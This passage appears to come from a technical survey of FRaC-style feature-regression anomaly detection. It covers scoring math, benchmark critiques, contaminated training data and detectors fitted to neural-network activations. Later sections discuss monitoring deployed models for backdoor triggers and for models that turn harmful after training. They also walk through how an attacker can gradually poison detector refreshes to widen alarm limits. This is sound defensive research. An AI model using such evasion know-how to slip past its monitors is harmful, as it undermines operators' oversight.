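A simple fix is to add each feature's own surprisal to the conditional sum. With two features, this gives exactly 2*J*, because the added terms cancel the subtracted ones. In the Gaussian example, this means adding the squared feature values to *S*. The totals are 33.7 for (4, 4) and 40 for (1, −1), twice their squared Mahalanobis distances, so the combined score flags both.

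With more features, the terms no longer cancel exactly, but the score can still miss some broken relationships. Suppose a table records each of the two features twice, and each second reading has a small independent error with variance 0.01. A sample has the value 1 for both copies of the first feature and −1 for both copies of the second. The copies agree, so every prediction is close to the actual value. The feature-regression sum is about 1.9, compared with a normal average of 4, and no value is extreme on its own. Neither part of the combined score detects the clash between the two features, although the squared Mahalanobis distance is 20.

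Duplicated information can therefore hide the kind of anomaly that feature regression handles best. One way around this is to put the features in order and predict each one only from those before it. The first feature's score is its ordinary surprisal, and each later feature's score is its surprisal given the earlier values. If the predicted distributions are correct, these scores add up to the joint surprisal, which doesn't count duplicated information twice. For (4, 4), the Gaussian terms are 16 for the first value and 0.84 for the second, which add up to the squared Mahalanobis distance. But with imperfect predictors, the result depends on the order, and the sum no longer tests every feature against all the others.

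A user can also run a separate distance-based detector. *LogDP* (2021) combines dependency and proximity information to find anomalies in computer logs. A second detector generally helps to the extent that it catches anomalies the first one misses, but its false alarms count toward the same limit.

### What nonlinear predictors add

Nonlinear predictors can detect violations that leave every correlation unchanged. In the earlier example, one feature is always the square of another. If the unsquared feature follows a standard normal distribution, linear feature regression and Mahalanobis distance both give a score of 8.5 to (2, 4), which obeys the rule, and only 4.5 to (2, 0), which breaks it. A flexible predictor would learn to expect 4 for the second feature when the first is 2, so (2, 0) would leave a residual of −4. *LogDP* uses small neural networks as predictors because earlier relation-based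 log detectors could represent only linear relations.

A flexible predictor doesn't help when the usual relationship allows several values for the predicted feature. In the same example, a second value of 4 is compatible with a first value of either 2 or −2, and a predictor that minimizes squared error outputs their average, zero. If normal samples form a ring around the origin, symmetry makes the prediction zero for both features everywhere, so a sample at the empty centre has no residual. To catch it, the detector needs an error model that assigns low probability to zero error, or a predictor that outputs a distribution.

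Whether the score misses extreme samples also depends on the learner. A linear predictor extends the usual relationship beyond the training data, so its residual at (4, 4) is small. A regression tree cannot output more than the highest average among its groups of training samples. If that average were 2.5, the residual at (4, 4) would be 1.5, more than three times the usual error, and the detector would probably flag the sample. But it would also flag legitimate extreme inputs, because the large residual comes from the tree's inability to extrapolate.

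Hyndman and Frazier point out the same ambiguity in conditional surprisals generally. A value can have a high surprisal because it is unusual given the other features, or because those features are themselves atypical and the regression fits poorly there, and we can't tell which from a large residual alone.

Another refinement lets the expected error vary between samples. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) compares each residual with the residual expected in that sample's context, because an unusually large grape may be no bigger than an unusually small apple. Its derivation assumes Laplace-distributed errors, so surprisal grows in proportion to the residual rather than its square, and one extreme value is less likely to dominate than under a Gaussian error model.

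### Neighbours, gaps and joint density

The local outlier factor (LOF) needs no predictors. It divides the average density around a sample's nearest neighbours by the density around the sample itself, so a sample in a much sparser spot than its neighbours gets a high score. LOF can catch both (4, 4) and (1, −1) because few normal samples lie near either point. It can also handle curved or ring-shaped normal data without learning an equation for the shape. *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2019) reports simulations in which LOF easily detected anomalies at the centre of a ring.

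LOF's weakness is that it relies on distances and neighbours. When anomalies formed a cluster away from the normal points, LOF tended to mistake some of them for normal samples because they had each other as close neighbours. Searching for neighbours only among trusted normal samples avoids that problem, but distances still become harder to tell apart in tables with many features. *uLEAD-TabPFN* (2026) gives this as a reason to model dependencies between features instead. Feature regression can ignore irrelevant columns, but it depends on the columns having relationships that its predictors can learn.

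Hyndman and Frazier score a sample by its surprisal under a model of all its values together, which avoids the subtraction in FRaC's sum. When normal data have a single peak and symmetric elliptical contours, this score ranks samples in the same order as Mahalanobis distance.

To test it on anomalies in a gap between clusters, they simulated a single feature with two clusters, centred on −4 and 4, and placed ten of the 1,000 samples near zero as anomalies. Over 500 simulated data sets, their methods caught between 87% and 96% of the anomalies, while LOF with 50 neighbours caught 51%. In a preliminary run with 5 or 10 neighbours, LOF found almost none, again because the ten anomalies were close to one another. The test favoured joint surprisal because the fitted model was a mixture of two bell curves, the same form that generated the normal data.

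Feature regression can also miss anomalies that fall in a gap between clusters, as in the eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. Short eruptions usually precede short waits, and long eruptions precede long ones, with few cases in between. Hyndman and Frazier flagged three eruptions of 170 to 180 seconds followed by waits of about an hour, although neither the durations nor the waits were extreme. A straight line fitted to both clusters crosses the gap between them, so linear feature regression would give a small residual to any eruption in the gap near that line, even though such combinations are rare.

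Their framework also accepts conditional models, which resemble a single FRaC term. In one application, they chose the target and inputs by hand, looking for cricketers who unusually often finished an innings without being dismissed, given their scoring rate and the year they began playing. Trent Boult finished 46 of his 94 innings that way, while the model predicted 22. Sixteen players with at least 20 innings had a higher proportion, but his record was the second most surprising given the two inputs.

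A joint model would be better if we could always estimate one accurately. But Hyndman and Frazier acknowledge that density estimates are especially fragile where data are sparse, which is where anomalies lie. Their method tolerates errors in the estimated probabilities as long as the model ranks the most surprising samples correctly. FRaC avoids estimating a density over all the features at once, but loses the correct joint ranking.

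## Results on data tables and gene-expression samples

Most of the published evidence for FRaC comes from the group that invented it. In their 2010 paper, Noto and colleagues compared FRaC with two standard detectors, LOF and the one-class support vector machine, on 47 detection tasks, using training samples believed to be normal. The one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around most of the training samples and treats new samples outside it as anomalous. FRaC was generally more accurate than both detectors, and Noto and colleagues also found it more robust to irrelevant features.

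If two detectors were equally good, a given one would win 31 or more of the 47 tasks by luck only about one time in fifty. This calculation treats the tasks as independent, but tasks built from the same table tend to favour the same detector. It also doesn't account for the developers' choice of tasks or how well they set up the rival methods.

One-class support vector machines are sensitive to their settings. In the usual version, the user chooses how quickly a training sample's influence fades with distance. If it fades too quickly, almost every new sample falls outside the boundary, and if it fades too slowly, the boundary barely follows the data. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, a benchmark paper, describes a 2021 test by Soenen and colleagues of six detectors on 16 data sets. The one-class support vector machine came last unless the researchers optimised its settings. Optimising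 them requires labelled anomalies, which FRaC's users usually lack, so a poorly tuned version may be a realistic baseline, but beating it is weak evidence that predicting features is the better approach.

Another comparison in the same review tested four detectors on data derived from 19 base data sets, and LOF did best on local and dependency anomalies. FRaC is designed to detect dependency anomalies, so outperforming LOF on such data would be stronger evidence for FRaC than outperforming a one-class support vector machine.

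### Why FRaC may have done well

In their follow-up paper, Noto and colleagues examined why FRaC works well and reported that it beat LOF, one-class support vector machines and an existing feature-modelling method, whether or not the training data were known to be clean. The comparison with the feature-modelling method is the most informative because both methods predict features from other features, so prediction alone cannot explain FRaC's advantage. This suggests that the way FRaC turns errors into a score helped, although a different choice of learners could also have contributed.

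FRaC may also have an advantage over distance-based detectors on tables that mix numbers and categories. Distance-based detectors need every column on a comparable scale, and *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data* warns that the standard rescaling can backfire. Suppose we rescale a length to between 0 and 1 and code a yes-or-no column as 0 or 1. A difference of 0.1 in length then adds 0.01 to the squared distance between two samples, while a mismatch in the yes-or-no column adds 1, a hundred times as much. The user can reweight the columns, but has to decide how much each one should count.

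FRaC takes those weights from the data. If the yes-or-no column behaves like a coin flip that no other column predicts, both of its values have a surprisal of 0.69 nats. FRaC subtracts the column's entropy, which is also 0.69 nats, so the column adds zero to every sample's score. In a squared distance, 100 such columns would add about 50 on average, varying by about 5 between pairs of samples.

### How far the robustness to irrelevant features goes

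Irrelevant numerical columns reduce detection accuracy more than irrelevant coin flips do, because their terms in the anomaly score vary from sample to sample. The table shows how much more for the earlier two-feature example with correlation 0.9. We add columns of independent Gaussian noise to the clashing sample (1, −1) and to the normal samples, then compute how often the clashing sample scores above a randomly chosen normal sample. We assume that the covariance is known, so every linear predictor already ignores the noise columns.

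| Noise columns added | Plain distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance | Feature regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Feature regression holds up best, which fits the claim in the 2010 paper. But its advantage shrinks as columns are added, and with 10,000 columns it performs close to chance. In a test that adds a few dozen irrelevant features, it would look almost unaffected by noise, even though it could still fail on a gene-expression table.

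Learned predictors do worse than the table suggests, because they must learn which inputs to ignore. Suppose we fit ordinary linear regressions to 200 normal samples of the two related features and 100 noise columns. The regressions give the noise columns small weights by chance, which roughly doubles the typical squared error on new samples, from 0.19 to 0.39. Since the error model measures each residual against that typical error, the clash affects the score about half as much. Penalised regressions, decision trees or more training samples can reduce this drop.

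### Gene-expression samples

Gene-expression data are a hard test for feature regression because they have thousands of columns and often only a few dozen samples. To test CSAX, a method that builds on FRaC's scores for single genes, researchers at Tufts University collected microarray data sets and turned them into anomaly-detection tasks. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. Each data set has a table of expression levels and a file identifying the anomalous samples. A later version of the work added two more data sets, one on complications of preterm birth and one on second-trimester amniotic fluid.

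The group argues that two simpler approaches, comparing positions in feature space and looking for individual genes with abnormal activity, fail because there are so many genes and they naturally vary so much. It released the data, the labels and the average AUROC from its experiments, so other researchers can check the comparison. This is better than usual practice, because people who propose new detectors often compare them with standard ones on data they never publish, according to *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data*.

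Small medical data sets also make individual AUROC values unreliable. With ten anomalies and ten normal samples, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 0.13. An AUROC of 0.65 on one such task is weak evidence that a detector does better than guessing, and a gap of 0.05 between two detectors is very little evidence that one is better. Repeating the test with different training splits helps less than it seems to, because the same few patients appear every time.

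### Making FRaC affordable

The number of genes also makes FRaC slow. With 20,000 genes and ten folds, it needs 220,000 training runs, each with 19,999 inputs. If the time for one run grows in proportion to the number of inputs, doubling the number of genes quadruples the total training time.

The predictors can train independently, so 100 processors could in principle finish 200 hours of computing in about two hours, but the processor time would still cost money. Two shortcuts reduce the amount of computing required.

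One shortcut is to run FRaC on a random 5% of the features, repeat this ten times with different selections and combine the scores. Each run trains a twentieth as many predictors, and each predictor has about a twentieth as many inputs. If each predictor's training time were proportional to its number of inputs, ten runs would take about 2.5% of the full time. The saving is likely to be smaller, because part of the training time doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

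The other shortcut, random projection, replaces the original columns with fewer new ones, each a randomly weighted sum of all the originals. Categories have to be converted to numbers first. Distances between samples stay roughly the same if there are enough new columns. Reducing 20,000 columns to 1,000 would mean training a twentieth as many predictors, each with a twentieth as many inputs, and a single run would be enough.

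The loss of accuracy from random selection depends on the type of anomaly. Two particular genes have only a 1 in 400 chance of landing in the same 5% selection, and about a 2.5% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs. If each anomaly were a single broken relationship between two genes, the random selections would nearly always miss it. They are much more likely to detect anomalies that disturb many genes at once.

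Tests of either shortcut should focus on data sets where full FRaC works, because random anomaly scores can match full FRaC on data sets where it does no better than chance.

Both shortcuts make an alarm harder to interpret. With random selections, a large residual still belongs to a named gene, but about 60% of genes appear in none of the ten selections, so they have no residual to inspect. The genes that do appear are predicted from only a small part of the table, which could hide the relationship that best explains the anomaly.

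Random projection harms interpretation more, because no projected column corresponds to a gene. Suppose a table has 10,000 standardised features, all independent except the two in the clash, and the projection gives each feature a weight of 1 or −1. A projected column then has a standard deviation of about 100, and the clash shifts it by at most 2. Full FRaC would also struggle to detect this sample from its total score, but someone reading the individual terms could find two residuals more than four times their usual size, which isn't possible after projection.

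An engineer could combine the approaches by screening every sample with a version that needs less computation, then running the full detector only on the few samples flagged. This saves less than one might expect, because most of the computation goes into training the full detector. It also can't catch anomalies that the first screening missed.

### Some tasks are hard for every detector

Emmott and Das (2015) studied how much the task itself affects accuracy by generating detection tasks that varied in four ways:

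- how hard the individual anomalies are to tell from normal samples
- how common the anomalies are
- how tightly the anomalies cluster together
- how many of the features are relevant

Some detectors were clearly better than others, but differences between tasks affected accuracy more than the choice of detector did.

Judging FRaC by its AUROC requires comparing it with other methods on the same data. An AUROC of 0.9 may reflect an easy task. An AUROC of 0.5 may mean that the features carry no usable signal, that a disorder leaves the measured relationships intact, or that the training set is too small for FRaC to learn those relationships. On genetic data, a high AUROC can also mislead if the detector has picked up a difference in ancestry.

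In the Huntington's disease test described earlier, aTEMPO and CSAX both did little better than guessing until Pietras and colleagues narrowed the gene sets. Better scoring can't help much if the disease has hardly changed gene activity. The CSAX work at Tufts University includes a way to characterise how difficult an expression task is, and discusses how to estimate whether the task is feasible. It would be worth estimating feasibility before a full run.

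The mix of tasks can also determine which detector scores higher on a benchmark. In the earlier two-feature calculation, feature regression narrowly beat Mahalanobis distance on dependency anomalies but lost heavily on clustered ones. In a benchmark of only these two task types, feature regression would have the higher average only if dependency tasks outnumbered clustered ones by more than fourteen to one. That ratio depends on the anomalies in the example, but a developer who chooses tasks to test for broken relationships between features could easily produce an average that favours feature regression without intending to.

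### Independent benchmarks

Independent benchmarks would be the natural check on this, but the large ones have concentrated on other kinds of detector. *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data* tested 19 detectors on ten data sets. It sorts most of them into nearest-neighbour, clustering, statistical and subspace methods, and has no group for methods that predict each feature from the rest. It also covers only the unsupervised setup, so it couldn't confirm FRaC's main results, which rely on training samples believed to be normal.

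The choice of data also limits what we can learn from that benchmark about broken relationships. Goldstein and Uchida, who ran it, selected problems in which single samples are anomalous without further preparation of the data. They describe contextual anomalies separately, with the example of a temperature of 26°C, which is normal over the year but very odd in winter. Much of the work in such a case is recognizing that the month is needed. Once it is added as a column, this becomes an ordinary detection problem that suits feature regression, because a predictor can learn what temperature to expect in each month.

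*ADBench* is much larger, with 30 algorithms, 57 data sets and 98,436 experiments, but it does not include FRaC. Its data sets would still make a good test of FRaC, since the benchmark's designers had no stake in feature regression. A fair test would give every detector the same normal training samples and report each data set separately, including those where a plain nearest-neighbour distance performs best.

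### Predicting hidden table entries with neural networks

Newer methods still predict features but replace the thousands of separate predictors with one neural network. A common way to train it is to hide some entries in each row and have it predict them from the rest. To score a new row, the detector hides each entry in turn, compares the prediction with the real value and adds up the errors. This approach needs one large training run instead of several per feature. Because the network trains on rows with hidden entries, it can also handle missing values more naturally than FRaC can.

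Sharing one network also has drawbacks. FRaC can use a decision tree for a categorical column and a linear model for a numerical one, and a weak predictor for one column doesn't affect the others. A shared network has to learn all the relationships at once, and it has little training data when there are only eight or thirty patients. It also still needs something like FRaC's error models, because otherwise unpredictable columns would dominate the total.

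*uLEAD-TabPFN* avoids most of the training by using TabPFN, a network already trained to make predictions on a huge number of artificial tables. TabPFN takes a new table's training rows as part of its input and predicts the missing column of another row without changing its weights. uLEAD-TabPFN uses the frozen network to check whether each value fits the others. It also accounts for the uncertainty of the predictions, which serves much the same purpose as an error model.

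The uLEAD-TabPFN paper argues that earlier dependency-based detectors become unreliable on noisy or mixed data, and claims better robustness and scalability, even on tables with many features. This is the developers' own assessment, and it doesn't settle whether predicting table entries beats simple baselines in general. The method combines a new learned representation of the data with a pretrained predictor and a measure of uncertainty, so an improvement over older detectors need not come from better prediction. Applying nearest-neighbour distance to the same learned representation would be a useful control.

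*XION*, the detector that counts unusually large residuals in network traffic, was compared more directly with a simple baseline, an isolation forest. The forest splits the data at random and flags samples that are isolated after few splits. XION's developers set the forest's alarm threshold at the 90th percentile of its scores on harmless validation traffic, so about one harmless record in ten would raise an alarm. That rate would be too high for a busy network. However, the developers wanted to know whether broken dependencies carry a meaningful signal and how it relates to the forest's alarms, and they say they were not trying to optimise detection.

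To find out, they tracked the forest's score and the largest dependency violation over time and checked whether the two rose together. If they always did, XION would mainly help explain alarms that the forest already raises with less computation. If violations appeared during attacks that the forest misses, that would be a reason to run both detectors, unless violations also appeared throughout harmless traffic.

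## Choosing training data that is normal enough

Anomalies in the training data make later anomalies of the same kind look ordinary, for two reasons. The predictors learn part of the anomalous relationship, and the error models are fitted to larger errors, so large errors become less surprising.

Clean training data can be hard to get. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data* (Donné, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that monitor machines for faults. It attributes *contamination*, the presence of anomalies in supposedly normal training data, to scarce labels, imperfect maintenance logs, unnoticed faults and failing sensors. Slow faults are a particular problem because early wear can enter the training set as normal and weaken the detector's response to more serious wear later.

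### What contamination does to the score

In the two-feature example, normal samples have a correlation of 0.9. Suppose a share *e* of the training samples instead has a correlation of −0.9, with the same mean and variance, so that neither feature alone gives these samples away. The best linear predictor then has the slope

*b* = 0.9(1 − 2*e*)

and its errors have variance 1 − *b*². The sum of the squared standardized residuals, which determines FRaC's ranking here, is 2(1 + *b*)/(1 − *b*) for the clashing sample (1, −1) and 8(1 − *b*)/(1 + *b*) for the normal sample (2, 2).

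| Contamination | Slope | Error variance | Sum for (1, −1) | Sum for (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.19 | 38.0 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 0.88 | 0.22 | 31.9 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.34 | 19.1 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 12.3 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.71 | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| 31.5% | 0.33 | 0.89 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

When 5% of the training data is contaminated, the clashing sample's anomaly score falls by half. Above about 31% contamination, the detector ranks the normal sample as more anomalous than the clashing one.

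Contamination harms the overall ranking less, because the scores of most normal samples fall too. The detector's AUROC for separating new samples with correlation −0.9 from normal ones is about 0.85 after clean training, 0.83 with 5% contamination and 0.75 with 20%.

At low contamination, most of the drop in the sum comes from the error models. With 5% contamination, each residual of (1, −1) shrinks only from 1.9 to 1.81, while the error variance rises from 0.19 to 0.34. Refitting only the error models on clean samples raises the sum from 19 to about 33. If an engineer can check only fifty samples by hand, those samples should therefore be kept out of predictor training and used for the error models. A standard deviation estimated from fifty errors is typically off by about 10%, much less than the distortion from 5% contamination. With 20% contamination, refitting the error models raises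 the sum only from 6.7 to about 15, because the predictors also capture much less of the relationship between the features.

### Scattered anomalies and consistent clusters

The same number of training anomalies does more harm if they all look alike. Suppose 5% of the training samples lie exactly at (3, −3). A new sample at that point would then have a sum of 22, compared with 342 if the training data were clean. If the same number of anomalies lay equally far from the centre but in random directions, the sum would be 53, because they would widen the error models without training the predictors to fit a consistent wrong relationship.

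A sum of 22 would still stand out, since a straight line can't both follow the main band of data and pass through the cluster, but a decision tree can fit both. Among training samples whose first value is between 2.9 and 3.1, cluster samples outnumber normal ones almost sixty to one. A tree that splits finely enough would predict about −2.9 for the second value, so cluster samples would have almost no residual, and the prediction for a legitimate sample at (3, 3) would be off by 5.9.

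For flexible predictors, the overall share of anomalies in the training data can matter less than their share among similar samples. Even from a log with a million entries, a tree could learn to treat an attack as normal if a thousand entries came from one attack script and honest users rarely produced anything similar. The same number of unrelated data-entry mistakes would do much less harm.

Donné and colleagues' experiments suggest that the effect of contamination depends on how the anomalies are structured and distributed, as well as on how many there are. They didn't test FRaC, but a researcher could do so by using the task-generating method of Emmott, Das and colleagues to hold the number of anomalies constant while changing how tightly they cluster.

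### What FRaC's results on unlabelled data show

The best evidence that FRaC tolerates some contamination comes from the follow-up paper by Noto and colleagues, in which it outperformed three other detectors on unlabelled, mostly normal data. But all four detectors had to use the same contaminated data, so FRaC could have outperformed the others and still lost a good deal of accuracy relative to training on clean data.

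The result also depends on whether the anomalies in the data were scattered or clustered. Clusters of anomalies in the training data hurt LOF badly, but they can also hurt FRaC, especially if it uses decision trees. Doing better on scattered anomalies therefore wouldn't show that FRaC handles clustered ones well.

In the unsupervised setting, the samples to be scored are often the training samples, so the final predictors would give them residuals that are too small. The user can avoid this by scoring each sample with predictors trained on the other folds. This works for an isolated anomaly, but the predictors can still learn the same wrong relationship from similar anomalies in those folds.

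### Removing suspicious samples and refitting

A natural remedy is to train the detector, remove the highest-scoring training samples and train it again. In the two-feature example with 5% contamination, removing the top 5% of samples eliminates about 59% of the anomalies and about 2% of the normal samples. The remaining anomalies are mostly near the centre, where they have little effect on the fit. After retraining, the slope recovers to about 0.91, and the sum for (1, −1) rises from 19 to about 43.

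That is higher than the 38 from clean training, because the trimming also removed the normal samples with the largest residuals. The estimated error variance is now 0.17 instead of 0.19, so new normal samples score about 13% too high on average. Once most of the influential anomalies are gone, more rounds of trimming would make this worse.

Trimming works only if the first detector gives the anomalies high scores. In the decision-tree example, the cluster at (3, −3) gets low scores and the rare normal samples near (3, 3) get high ones, so trimming would remove those normal samples and leave the cluster.

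Google Research's *Unsupervised and semi-supervised anomaly detection with data-centric ML* (2023) describes a more cautious version called SRR (Self-supervised, Refine, Repeat). SRR trains several one-class classifiers, which each learn a boundary around normal data, and repeatedly refines the training data according to whether they agree about a sample. If the classifiers train on different subsets, an anomaly that distorts one may not distort the others. According to Donné and colleagues, SRR's developers reported gains over ordinary one-class detectors on an image data set with 10% contamination and a table of thyroid patients with 2.5%.

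Donné and colleagues compared SRR with several alternatives on four public data sets, covering servers, truck brakes, ship engines and bearings. Three of the methods used the same *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a sample and then tries to reconstruct it, with a large reconstruction error marking an anomaly:

- SRR removes the highest-scoring samples and retrains.
- WIRACAD keeps every sample but gives less weight to those that remain hard to reconstruct.
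- USDR trains on many subsets and compares each sample's error when it is in the training set with its error when it is left out.

FRaC could adopt any of the three, since each needs only a retrainable detector that produces an error for every sample. The USDR comparison suits FRaC especially well because it already trains on several folds. A large gap between the two errors suggests that a sample is unlike the rest of the data.

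These methods sometimes improved on standard detectors when clean training data weren't available, but the benefit varied greatly between data sets. The largest gains came on the time series and required much more computation. FRaC already needs thousands of training runs on a wide table, so even five rounds of refitting could require too much computation.

The study's results are hard to apply directly for two reasons. First, Donné and colleagues used labelled anomalies to choose each method's settings in the first experiment, then reused those settings in the second. Someone with an unlabelled log can't do this, and may not know how many samples to remove. Second, they raised the contamination in the second experiment by removing normal samples while keeping the anomalies. Going from 5% to 20% discards almost 80% of the normal samples, so any fall in accuracy reflects both a smaller training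 set and higher contamination.

### Fits that tolerate anomalies

A user can instead choose estimates that a few anomalies hardly affect. The simplest change is to estimate the spread of the errors from the median absolute residual rather than the standard deviation. For a normal distribution, multiplying it by 1.48 gives the standard deviation. In the two-feature example with 5% contamination, this change alone raises the sum for (1, −1) from 19 to about 30.

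Linear predictors can also be computed from a robust estimate of the covariance matrix, because the inverse of that matrix determines every regression coefficient. A standard method finds the most tightly packed subset of samples, usually at least half of them, by searching for the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. It then estimates the covariance from that subset and corrects for the missing tails. With enough samples, the method can tolerate contamination in nearly half of them. But if the subset has no more samples than the table has features, every such subset's covariance matrix has a determinant of zero, and the method can't choose between them. Most gene-expression tables have too few samples for this method unless the user first reduces the number of features.

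Robust autoencoders apply a similar idea to nonlinear data. They split each input into a part that the network can reconstruct and a small number of deviations, so the network doesn't have to learn the deviations. Donné and colleagues cite a 2017 test by Zhou and Paffenroth that mixed 265 anomalous handwritten digits with 4,859 normal ones. The robust autoencoder reached an F1 score of 0.64, compared with 0.37 for an isolation forest. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of anomalies caught, and a perfect score is 1. The comparison provides little evidence about FRaC, and it doesn't show how much of the gain came from robustness, because an isolation forest differs from an autoencoder in many other ways.

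### A trusted set that is clean but too narrow

Careful filtering can leave only some kinds of normal sample in the *trusted set*, the samples taken as normal during training. The detector will then flag the other kinds as anomalous.

Hand-labelled data are prone to leaving out difficult samples. Google Research points out that people label easy samples more confidently, and that some crowdsourced projects keep only the samples on which the labellers agree. The difficult samples then stay in the unlabelled data. If this removes the 10% of normal samples with the largest residuals for some feature, the estimated error variance falls by 38%, and a threshold meant to flag 1% of normal samples on that feature flags about 4%.

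The problem is worse when normal and anomalous samples come from different sources. FRaC reached an AUROC near 1.0 on a schizophrenia data set, but the researchers attributed this to differences in ancestry between the data sources. The frequencies of genetic variants and the relationships between neighbouring variants both differ between populations. If the healthy samples come mainly from one population, predictors trained on them will make larger errors on people from another, whether or not those people are ill.

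Small differences between data sources can add up to a nearly perfect AUROC. Suppose changing the source raises each feature's term by a tenth of its standard deviation, a shift too small to notice in a single feature. Over 1,000 independent features, the total rises by about 3.2 of its own standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.99. FRaC's ability to combine many weak signals is useful when the disease causes them, but a high score could come from either the disease or the source.

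The best check is to run the detector on healthy people from the same source as the patients. If they score as high as the patients, the detector has learned to recognise the source. Training on a mixture of sources helps only if the mixture includes healthy people from each one. Otherwise the disease and the source remain confounded, and no detector can separate them.

### Gathering and checking trusted data for a deployed model

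An engineer monitoring a deployed neural network has the same choice between clean and broad data. Prompts written by staff are easy to vouch for, but staff don't write the way customers do. Customer traffic covers the right range but may already contain attacks. A reasonable compromise is to draw a random sample of real traffic, review it, and add staff prompts only for uses the sample covers poorly.

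Erik Jenner lists the shift between trusted inputs and normal untrusted ones as one factor that affects how hard it is to detect anomalous mechanisms. A test with no such shift will therefore overstate how well a detector performs when it has to work with an older or narrower trusted set. If the concern is a model that behaves well throughout training and turns harmful later, there is no specially verified set, and the trusted data are just the model's normal training data.

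If reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen inputs and find no anomalies, they can be about 95% confident that anomalies make up less than 1% of the traffic. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would need to examine about 3,000 inputs and still find none. Both figures assume that reviewers recognise every anomaly, but they would miss a backdoor trigger that looks like an ordinary phrase, however many inputs they read.

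An engineer can check whether the training data is too narrow without having any anomalies to test on. The engineer groups the trusted inputs by source, language, date or type of user, then leaves out one group at a time, trains the detector on the rest and scores the missing group. If one month's ordinary traffic gets high anomaly scores from a detector trained on the other months, next month's traffic may well score high too. A group can also score high because it contains real anomalies, so someone should read its highest-scoring inputs before adding more like them to the training data.

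A clean set can also make unlabelled traffic more informative. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018) studies the case where a clean training set is paired with an unlabelled set that contains some anomalies. If the user knows an upper limit on the share of anomalies, the paper's algorithm can guarantee a minimum detection rate with high probability, and it is designed to keep false alarms low.

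An upper limit on the share of anomalies in live traffic is enough to calculate a minimum detection rate. Suppose 1% of clean samples and 3% of live samples score above some threshold, and anomalies make up at most 5% of live traffic. If their share is exactly 5%, normal samples account for 0.95 percentage points of the 3%, which leaves 2.05 points for the anomalies. The detector must be catching 2.05/5, or 41%, of them. If anomalies are rarer, it must be catching a larger fraction to produce the same 3%, so 41% is the minimum, apart from sampling error.

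The calculation assumes that normal live inputs are distributed like the clean ones. If the normal inputs have shifted, they could account for the whole excess, and the detector might be catching no anomalies.

### Refreshing the trusted set

A trusted set goes out of date as users, products and attackers change. Google Research gives the example of financial fraud, where criminals may adapt after the labelling is finished.

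Some drift changes only the mix of known groups. Suppose a bank's detector raises false alarms on 0.5% of payments made at home and 10% of those made while travelling. If 5% of payments come from travellers, the overall false alarm rate is just under 1%. In a holiday season with 40% travellers, it rises to 4.3%, although the rate within each group is unchanged. DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, recommends a separate threshold for each group within the normal data, which keeps the overall rate nearly constant even if the proportions change dramatically. It also warns that small groups can have too few samples. Separate thresholds don't help when behaviour changes within a group or when a new group appears.

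Those changes require new training data. The easiest source is recent traffic that raised no alarm, but this excludes harmless new behaviour that the detector flags, which is what the refresh should add. It also includes any attack that the detector misses, and the next version may then give that attack an even lower anomaly score.

An attacker can exploit this deliberately. Suppose a detector monitors one residual, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in normal traffic, and raises an alarm 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. At every refresh, the operator replaces the training data with recent traffic that raised no alarm and recalculates the mean and standard deviation. The attacker supplies a fixed share of the traffic and always places it just inside the current limit. Ignoring the few normal samples that the alarm removes, the outcome depends on the attacker's share:

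- At 5%, the limit moves from 2.5 to about 3.1 and stops.
- At 10%, it moves to about 4.8 and stops.
- Above about 14%, it keeps moving, and the attacker can eventually send inputs as extreme as they like.

An attacker is unlikely to control 14% of all traffic, but controlling 14% of the traffic in a rare language or from a single new app is much easier. A flexible predictor or a separate threshold for that group would then give the attacker the same opportunity. Estimating the spread from the median, as described above, slows the movement considerably because a minority of extreme values barely affects a median.

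The operator can choose samples for retraining the detector at random from all traffic, including inputs that raised alarms, and have people review them before they enter the training set. This takes more work than reusing unflagged traffic, but it can admit harmless new behaviour without automatically admitting attacks the detector missed. Limiting how many samples any one account can contribute makes it harder for an attacker to supply a large share of the training set.

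It also helps to keep a fixed set of verified normal inputs and known attacks that never enters training. The operator scores this set with both the old and new detectors before switching. If the known attacks score closer to normal than before, the new training data may contain similar attacks, or the refresh may have widened the error models too far. A gradual attack can pass this check if the operator compares each version only with the previous one, so the operator should also compare the new detector with the oldest version whose training data were thoroughly reviewed.

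If a detector runs on hidden activations, the operator should store the trusted inputs as well as their activations. Retraining the network changes its activations even on identical inputs, so after each update the operator has to run the trusted inputs through the new network and refit the detector.

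## Fitting the detector to a network's hidden activations

To fit a detector to the activations from a trusted set, an engineer must decide which layers to read, which tokens to use, how to express the activations as columns, what kind of predictor to train and how to combine scores from several layers. The published detectors discussed below are related to FRaC but not identical to it, and their developers faced most of the same choices.

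### Which layer to read

In most large language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the *residual stream*. Reading the stream after a given layer gives one activation vector per token.

Different anomalies show up in different layers. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) fitted Gaussian density models to the intermediate layers of three language models. In RoBERTa, the best performer, grammatical anomalies raised surprisal in earlier layers than semantic anomalies did. Commonsense violations did not raise it in any intermediate layer.

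Image classifiers behave similarly. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) scored several layers of a vision model separately. Close-up textures and digitally corrupted photographs stood out most in earlier layers, while artistic renditions of familiar objects did in the last one.

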